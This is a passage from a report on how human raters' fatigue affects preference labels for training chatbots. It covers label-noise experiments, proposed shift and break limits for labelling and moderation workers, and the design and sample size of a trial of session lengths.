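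Real labelling data add little to this estimate. Abdulmumin and colleagues found that two of the three Setswana students produced more runs of at least five identical labels from the fifth batch onwards, but they counted runs of any label, so the result doesn't show that the students came to favour a particular one. The English mammogram readers did drift in one direction, but this made them more accurate.

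### Training on deliberately wrong labels

Many researchers have flipped labels in existing datasets to see how well training works when some labels are wrong. Wang's team did this for reward models and for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains the chatbot on the preference labels without a separate reward model. The table shows how often GPT-5 judged the trained chatbot better than the same chatbot before preference training on Anthropic's public dialogue data.

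| Model | Method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Reward model | 80.0% | 78.3% | 69.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | DPO | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | DPO with correction | 90.8% | 90.4% | 85.6% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | Reward model | 63.4% | 55.5% | 43.9% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | DPO | 75.4% | 68.2% | 58.2% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | DPO with correction | 83.4% | 81.2% | 73.0% |

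Flipping a fifth of the labels lowered the ordinary methods' win rates by about 2 to 8 points, but fatigue is likely to cause a much smaller disturbance. The original labels already contain mistakes. If their error rate is 16%, flipping a fifth of them at random raises it to about 30%, while flipping only about 7% raises it by five points. If the loss in win rate is roughly proportional to the share of labels flipped, flipping 7% would lower the win rate by between half a point and three points, again assuming that every label comes from a tired rater.

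Xu and colleagues cite a less reassuring 2024 study by Gao, Alon and Metzler, in which flipping 10% more labels could reduce the win rate by 30%. Because results differ this much, a developer can't safely apply a figure from somebody else's model to their own.

For the corrected version of DPO in the table, Wang and colleagues changed the training formula to allow for flipped labels. With a fifth of the labels flipped, it did better than ordinary DPO did on the original labels. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* similarly reports that its method, trained with 10% to 30% of labels flipped, won between 53% and 55% of comparisons against ordinary DPO trained on the unflipped labels. Oddly, it did best with the most flips, though this may be chance. The unflipped labels weren't perfect. According to *PLC-DPO* (2026), 22.9% of the labels in a held-out part of the same dataset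 didn't match an independent reward model's preferences.

These methods can't reliably identify individual wrong labels. When *PLC-DPO* flipped 20% of labels, its method estimated an average error probability of 0.47 for the flipped labels and 0.20 for the untouched ones. Such estimates are useful for weighting thousands of labels, but it would be unfair to dock a rater's pay based on them.

A developer may also fail to notice the damage. Wu trained reward models on 160,800 pairs with up to half of the labels swapped. Swapping 10% reduced a small model's accuracy on test pairs by only 0.9 percentage points. But the average gap between the rewards of better and worse answers shrank much faster, halving when Wu swapped about 16% of labels for the small model and 33% for a larger one. Random mistakes also made the small model favour longer answers more strongly. The correlation between an answer's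 length and its reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped, perhaps because length is easy to learn when subtler signs of quality are hard to detect.

The effect also depends on which labels are wrong. Wu swapped the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the clearest difference between the answers or the 30% with the smallest. Swapping the clear ones changed the small model's ranking on 23% of test pairs, and swapping the close ones changed it on 40%, nearly as many as swapping half of all labels at random. Tired raters probably make most of their extra mistakes on close pairs. But a rater who guesses gets about half of those right, while Wu swapped all of them, so the experiment overstates the harm of guessing.

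*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) comes closer to simulating guesses. It used labels on a seven-point scale, from "much worse" to "much better", and replaced some with random ones, which it suggests may resemble the work of tired or inattentive raters. Replacing a quarter of the labels lowered the reward model's average score on a standard test from 84% to 80%, and replacing half lowered it to 76%. On a second test, replacing a quarter made no difference. A random label lands on the opposite side of the scale only three times in seven, so replacing a quarter of the labels reverses about 11% of them.

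The same paper reports that its reward model is robust to "systematic shift", but the labels in that experiment moved one step up or down with equal probability, so it did not test a lean that raters share. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) comes closer to testing one by using error rates that differ between the two possible labels, and reports that its method still works well. Neither experiment made raters favour a trait such as length. Ordinary corrections should struggle with that kind of error, because they work best when wrong labels contradict the rest of the data, and labels that all lean towards longer answers are consistent with one another.

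### When the same raters test the model

A bias that tired raters share can do more damage in testing than random mistakes, because it can change which version wins. Suppose a new version of a chatbot is slightly worse than the old one and would win 48% of comparisons judged by rested raters. Its answers are longer, and tiredness makes the raters as a group pick the longer answer three percentage points more often. The new version then wins 51% of comparisons, and the developer may release it.

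Collecting more comparisons makes the mistake more convincing. If the two versions are equally good, the same bias toward length means the wordier one wins 53% of comparisons. With 1,000 independent comparisons, that result is just short of statistical significance. With 4,000, it is nearly four standard errors from an even split, and the developer will be almost certain that the wordier version is better.

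Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that testing a reward model on labels held back from its training data won't reveal the problem, because the test labels contain the same bias. A reward model that has learned the bias will agree with those labels more often. If the developer then uses that reward model to train a chatbot and has the same late shift compare it with the old version, the raters will tend to prefer the new one because of the habit their earlier labels taught it.

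## Setting a shift limit and testing it

No published study gives the hour at which a rater's labels become unreliable, so a developer has to start with provisional limits and test them on its own raters. It can do this in five steps:

1. Adopt the Directive's limits on hours and rest as a floor for health, wherever the raters live.
2. Limit the length of shifts and unbroken sessions for accuracy.
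3. Set separate rules for night work and distressing content.
4. Record all paid time, including meetings and waiting.
5. Run a randomised trial of session length, the limit that is easiest to test.

The trial can change the session limit but shouldn't change the minimum health protections, since raters may label accurately even on a schedule that deprives them of sleep.

### Limits already in use

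Few outsiders have seen the working hours set in moderation or labelling contracts. For *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (2026), Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues helped five workers use the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, to demand their files from two outsourcing firms, Teleperformance and Sama. Four of them received a contract or appointment letter. Teleperformance's documents set a week of 45 to 48 hours, on shifts assigned by supervisors, and allow "additional hours" when business requires them. Sama's set a 45-hour week and let the firm require more hours without extra pay. Fairwork reports that Sama has since removed such wording from its templates. Under the Directive's 48-hour limit on the average week, a contract for 48 hours leaves no room for regular overtime.

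Fairwork's standard for AI suppliers caps the normal week at the national limit, or at 40 hours in countries without one. Breaks also follow the national rule, or one hour for every eight worked where there is none. Because the national limit takes precedence, Kenya's 52-hour week would meet the standard.

Unions have proposed tighter limits on work with distressing material. UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens*, based on a survey of 206 content moderators and interviews with more than forty workers, recommends at most one hour a day and five hours a week of the worst content, with rotation to other tasks and no quotas. In Kenya, the Data Labelers Association wants a code of conduct that includes the right to take breaks, according to AFP (2025). WageIndicator's *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers* reports that the association is drafting a code for employers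 with the Ministry of Labour. OpenAI told AFP that it has strict rules for its subcontractors on workplace safety and fair pay, but such rules prevent long shifts only if they set a maximum shift length.

### The Directive as a floor for health

A developer should ask its suppliers to limit each rater to 48 hours of work in any single week, with at least 11 hours off between shifts and 35 hours off in a row each week. The 48-hour limit is stricter than the Directive, which lets employers average the hours over several months.

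The 11-hour minimum for daily rest has the strongest support, because too little sleep affects people immediately. The 48-hour weekly cap includes a safety margin, since the evidence of harm is fairly good only from 55 hours a week. Applying the cap to every week, rather than to an average, is a precaution against the 60-hour weeks that averaging permits.

A lower cap costs raters money unless their hourly pay rises. A 48-hour week comes to 208 hours a month, so the men in WageIndicator's Kenyan survey who worked 229 would lose 9% of their income and need 10% more per hour to make it up. The developer can write that increase into the contract but can't easily make sure the supplier passes it on.

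Raters may also use the freed hours to work for another platform. The Data Labelers Association told WageIndicator about a worker with three jobs who earned less than $300 a month in total, and someone in that position will probably fill any free hours with other work. Better pay reduces the pressure to do this but doesn't remove it, so one developer's cap will reduce only some raters' total hours. The developer is still responsible for the hours it buys, but it shouldn't claim to have limited anyone's total working week.

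### Shift and session limits for accuracy

A reasonable starting point is eight paid hours a shift, in sessions of up to 90 minutes separated by paid 15-minute breaks. The evidence for eight hours is moderate and indirect. Accidents and radiologists' errors become more common late in long shifts, while Swedish nurses' judgements hadn't changed noticeably after six or seven hours.

The evidence for 90 minutes is weak. It comes mainly from the 1.6-hour turning point among the EuroCity raters, and the second group didn't show one. Laboratory studies give much stronger support for taking breaks than for any particular break length or spacing.

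These limits suit people who tag images or compare answers. A chemist who spends an afternoon on one rubric should choose her own breaks, and having a second chemist review the rubric will do more for its quality than timing her work.

Scheduled breaks don't help if the quota leaves no time to take them. A moderator in Tunisia told UNI Global Union that daily video targets had more than doubled in a year and that people could meet them only by skipping meals and rest. IHRB's *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation* describes interviews with 113 moderators and labellers in Colombia, Kenya and the Philippines, some of whom reported long hours without breaks.

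Piece rates and bonuses also reward people for working through their breaks. The contracts that Tighanimine and colleagues obtained make up to 20% of monthly pay depend on targets they don't specify, and UNI Global Union found moderators who earned as much as half their pay from productivity bonuses. The developer should require hourly pay that continues during breaks, and set any target per hour of actual rating. Some raters will then work more slowly, and the buyer will want to check their output, which brings back some of the pressure.

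Many freelancers chose this work for its flexibility, and AWU-CWA and TechEquity found that American data workers value it too. A platform can set a session limit and still let raters start when they like and take their break at any point between 60 and 90 minutes into a session. That won't satisfy a student who has only Saturdays free and would rather work straight through.

### Night work and distressing content

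Most rating can wait until morning, so the best rule is to avoid night work. The evidence on sleep loss strongly supports this rule, but the evidence on accuracy is weaker because the increases in radiologists' errors at night are small and inconsistent. If a client needs answers overnight, the shift should end by about 3 a.m., when the body clock's low point begins, and the firm should offer the health assessment that the Directive gives night workers. Firms can also exempt some people from night shifts, as Sama does for new mothers for at least five months after they return from leave, according to Fairwork.

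For distressing content, UNI Global Union's limits of one hour a day and five hours a week are the best starting point available. There is a good case for some limit. OSHwiki, the online encyclopedia of the EU's workplace-safety agency (EU-OSHA), reports that reviewers often have symptoms comparable to post-traumatic stress disorder, particularly after repeated exposure. EU-OSHA's *Behind the screen* also lists limited exposure and adequate breaks among the protective measures.

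A one-hour limit has much less support. UNI Global Union argues that its cap mirrors good practice in the emergency services, but its examples are mostly of debriefing, counselling and rotation. A one-hour cap also means eight people must share a queue that one person used to review all day. Nobody seems to have measured whether sharing the work this way reduces the total harm.

Reviewers also need to keep their pay if they refuse such material. Two moderators told the union that their software let them switch off the worst content, but that they then received few or no tasks and no pay for the time. Others had stopped using blurring tools because labelling required them to see the details and blurring lowered their performance scores.

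### Recording all paid time

The supplier should record when each session and break starts and ends, as well as meetings, training and compulsory waiting, so that the buyer can check these limits.

Workers at Sama told Fairwork that time spent in meetings, in wellness sessions and on correcting tasks could go unpaid. Sama responded by counting compulsory activities, and delays beyond a worker's control, as paid working time. Some workers also said they were pressured to work unpaid overtime under threat of dismissal, and a written policy alone can't stop that. Eurofound reports that unpaid hours also burden online platform workers in the EU, especially those who do the work for a side income.

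Raters should get a copy of their records every month. Teleperformance told one of the workers in Tighanimine and colleagues' study that it deletes attendance records once an employee's account has been inactive for more than 12 or 20 months, so the records may be gone if someone asks for them later.

Suppliers' logs will not show a second job like the one Michael Geoffrey Asia described to Koebler. A supplier can ask raters about other jobs in confidence and promise not to penalise anyone for the answer, but a rater on a short contract has good reason not to disclose them. Including items with known answers in the first half-hour of a shift can show whether raters arrive tired, which protects the data but does nothing for the raters' health.

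Recording more working time can also increase surveillance. AlgorithmWatch reports that outsourcing firms in Kenya use measures such as idle time when deciding whether to renew contracts or discipline staff. The buyer can limit the log to start and finish times and forbid its use in discipline. Sama stopped using screen-monitoring software in 2023, so a large labelling firm can evidently operate without it. Raters still have to trust that firms keep to such limits, and one Sama worker told Fairwork that managers control even toilet visits.

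### A Madrid schedule and a Nairobi schedule

An employed rater in Madrid compares chatbot answers from Monday to Friday, 9.00 to 17.45. She rates in four 90-minute sessions, which start at 9.00, 10.45, 12.30 and 14.45. She has three paid breaks of 15 minutes and an unpaid lunch from 14.00 to 14.45. From 16.30 she attends meetings, reads guidelines or does training. She is paid for eight hours a day and spends six of them rating.

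The Nairobi team works for a client in San Francisco. In winter, the client's working day of 9.00 to 17.00 is 20.00 to 4.00 in Nairobi. Raters compare ordinary answers and review violent images. Suppose the supplier, whose contracts are for 45 hours a week, first proposes five nights a week from 19.30 to 5.00, with an unpaid half-hour meal at midnight and no other breaks.

A revised schedule runs from 17.00 to 1.30, five times a week, with an unpaid half-hour meal and three paid 15-minute breaks. Each rater reviews violent images from 17.30 to 18.30, before night time begins, and spends the rest of the shift on ordinary work in sessions of up to 90 minutes.

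The table counts paid breaks as working time, which is the cautious choice, and treats 22.00 to 6.00 as night.

| Limit | Madrid | Nairobi, first proposal | Nairobi, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 hours in any week | 40 | 45 | 40 |
| 11 hours between shifts (12 in Spain) | 15¼ | 14½ | 15½ |
| 35 hours off in a row each week (36 in Spain) | 63¼ | 62½ | 63½ |
| A break if the day exceeds six hours | Yes | Yes | Yes |
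| Average of 8 hours per 24 for night workers | No night work | 7.5 | 6.7 |
| 8 hours in any 24 for night work under heavy strain | No night work | 9, fails | 8 |
| 8 paid hours a shift | 8 | 9, fails | 8 |
| 90 minutes a session | 90 minutes | 4½ hours, fails | 90 minutes |
| Night shift ends by 3.00 | No night work | 5.00, fails | 1.30 |
| 1 hour a day and 5 a week of distressing content | None | No cap, fails | 1 a day, 5 a week |

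Spain also has a yearly maximum of 1,826 hours, according to Fairwork (2024). At 40 hours a week, the Madrid rater reaches it after about 46 weeks, which leaves a little over six weeks for leave and public holidays. At the 2025 minimum wage of €9.26 an hour, also from Fairwork, her paid breaks cost about €7 a day before the employer's social contributions.

The first Nairobi proposal meets the Directive's ordinary limits on weekly hours, rest and night work, and it is well within Kenyan law. It would break the Directive only if reviewing violent images counts as heavy mental strain. A buyer that copied only the ordinary limits into its supply contract would therefore have to accept nine-hour night shifts.

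The revised schedule has drawbacks. In winter the client loses the last two and a half hours of cover. Raters still finish late five times in a row, and the supplier has to get them home safely at 1.30. They should keep their full monthly pay although they work five hours less a week. Replacing those hours costs the buyer 12.5% more in wages, or roughly $30 a month per rater at Sama's minimum monthly wage of 30,805 shillings (about $238). A supplier may still refuse the schedule if a competitor offers the client all-night cover for less.

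### A trial of break schedules

The developer could test session length on the Madrid team by comparing two schedules. The short-session schedule is the timetable above. On the long-session schedule, raters work for three hours, have lunch, rate for another three and go home 45 minutes earlier. Both schedules include six hours of rating, the same meetings and training, and the same pay.

Forty raters work for two weeks on each schedule, in an order randomized for each person. Everyone's tasks come from the same randomly ordered queue, so nobody can put off the hard ones until after a break. The software mixes in ten known-answer items an hour, some harmful and some harmless. It also includes hidden repeats of items from the same day and earlier days.

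The main measure is the share of known-answer items that raters get wrong, with missed harmful answers and false alarms counted separately. Repeating some items without telling the raters also helps check whether their judgements drift in one direction. Before the trial, the developer should write down the main measure and how large a difference would make it change the schedule, so that it can't pick a convenient result afterwards.

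Raters will know which schedule they are on, and someone who likes going home early may try harder during the long sessions, but the analyst doesn't need to know which group is which. The developer should also ask raters which schedule they prefer and, if accuracy is about the same, choose on that basis.

The trial creates a privacy problem because it scores individuals. An analyst outside the firm should hold the key that links scores to names and give managers only pooled results. In a team of 40, a manager may still guess who had a bad week. Raters should be free to refuse to take part, though those on temporary contracts may feel they have to agree.

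The trial does not include shifts of ten or twelve hours, because assigning them would break the limits the developer has just adopted. The evidence for the eight-hour limit will therefore still come from other jobs.

### How many labels the trial needs

Suppose the error rate is 4.2% on short sessions and 5.2% on long ones. For a test at the 5% significance level with an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the number of scored labels in each arm of the trial is:

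n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

n = 7.84 × (0.0402 + 0.0493) / 0.01² ≈ 7,000

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the bell curve that correspond to 5% significance and 80% power.

The formula assumes independent labels. In a simpler trial where each rater works on only one schedule, one careless person can affect many labels in the same arm. If each rater contributes 50 scored labels and the intraclass correlation, which measures how alike one rater's errors are, is 0.02, the design effect is:

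1 + (50 − 1) × 0.02 = 1.98

Each arm then needs about 13,900 labels from 278 raters. Collecting more labels from each rater reduces the number of raters needed, but not below 7,000 × 0.02 = 140 per arm.

A correlation of 0.02 may also be too low. The differences between raters that Liao and colleagues estimated for the EuroCity pictures correspond very roughly to correlations of 0.05 to 0.08. At 50 labels per rater, correlations in that range would raise the requirement to between 24,000 and 35,000 labels per arm.

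Having everyone work on both schedules avoids most of this problem, because a careless rater then adds errors to both. The developer then needs about 7,000 scored labels per schedule, plus extra to allow for raters' good and bad days. Forty raters who each see ten known-answer items an hour produce 24,000 scored labels in two weeks. That is enough even if errors by the same rater on the same day have a correlation of 0.04.

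Including ten known-answer items an hour is easy when a label takes seconds. A rater who needs two and a half minutes to compare a pair of chatbot answers completes only 24 pairs an hour, so two known-answer items an hour may be the practical maximum. The team would then need at least three weeks on each schedule, without allowing for day-to-day variation in performance.

Hidden repeats require many more labels because rested raters often change their answers too. If raters change 20% of their answers in short sessions, detecting a rise to 21% takes about 25,500 repeats per schedule.

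A daily average can also hide a rise in errors late in a session. If errors rise only in the third hour of each long session, an increase of three percentage points there raises the daily average by only one. Detecting a rise from 4.2% to 7.2% takes only about 930 labels per schedule from those hours. A developer that expects this pattern should name the third and sixth hours of rating as its main comparison before the trial starts.

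### Shorter sessions or extra votes

If long sessions do cause more mistakes, the developer can either shorten them or keep them and buy more votes. The three breaks in Madrid take 45 minutes in total, which adds 12.5% to the cost of six hours of rating.

Suppose three raters label each item and the majority decides. Adding two votes to every item costs 67% more, but the developer needs them only when the first three raters disagree. Once three people agree, two further votes can't change the majority. If there are two possible labels and raters err independently at rate e, the first three will split on this share of items:

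3e(1 − e)

At an error rate of 5.2%, that is 14.8% of items, so the extra votes increase the number of labels by about 10% (0.148 × 2/3).

| Response | Extra cost | Wrong labels if tired raters err 5.2% of the time | Wrong labels if they err 8.4% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, three votes | 0% | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| Breaks that restore a 4.2% error rate | 12.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Two more votes on split items | 10% or 15% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
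| Two more votes on every item | 67% | 0.1% | 0.5% |

If tiredness raises the error rate by one percentage point, extra votes on items where raters disagree are cheaper than breaks and give more accurate labels. If it doubles the error rate, breaks are slightly cheaper, provided they prevent the whole increase.

Platforms that already buy many votes may not need more. Liao and colleagues simulated a rule that cancels votes likely to disagree with the majority. It removed 35% of the votes and left more than 99.9% of the majority labels unchanged. But nine of the 87 raters lost more than half of their work, so if a platform pays by the task, its savings would come largely from those raters' pay.

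When only one rater judges each pair of chatbot answers, the developer can offset random mistakes by collecting more pairs. Breaks that cost 12.5% pay for themselves through accuracy alone if they prevent the average error rate over the whole day from rising from 16% to about 18%. No study has shown that breaks have an effect of that size on preference labels.

More votes or more pairs will not correct a mistake that most tired raters share. A developer that finds such a mistake has to shorten the sessions or stop using the labels from the hours when it appears.
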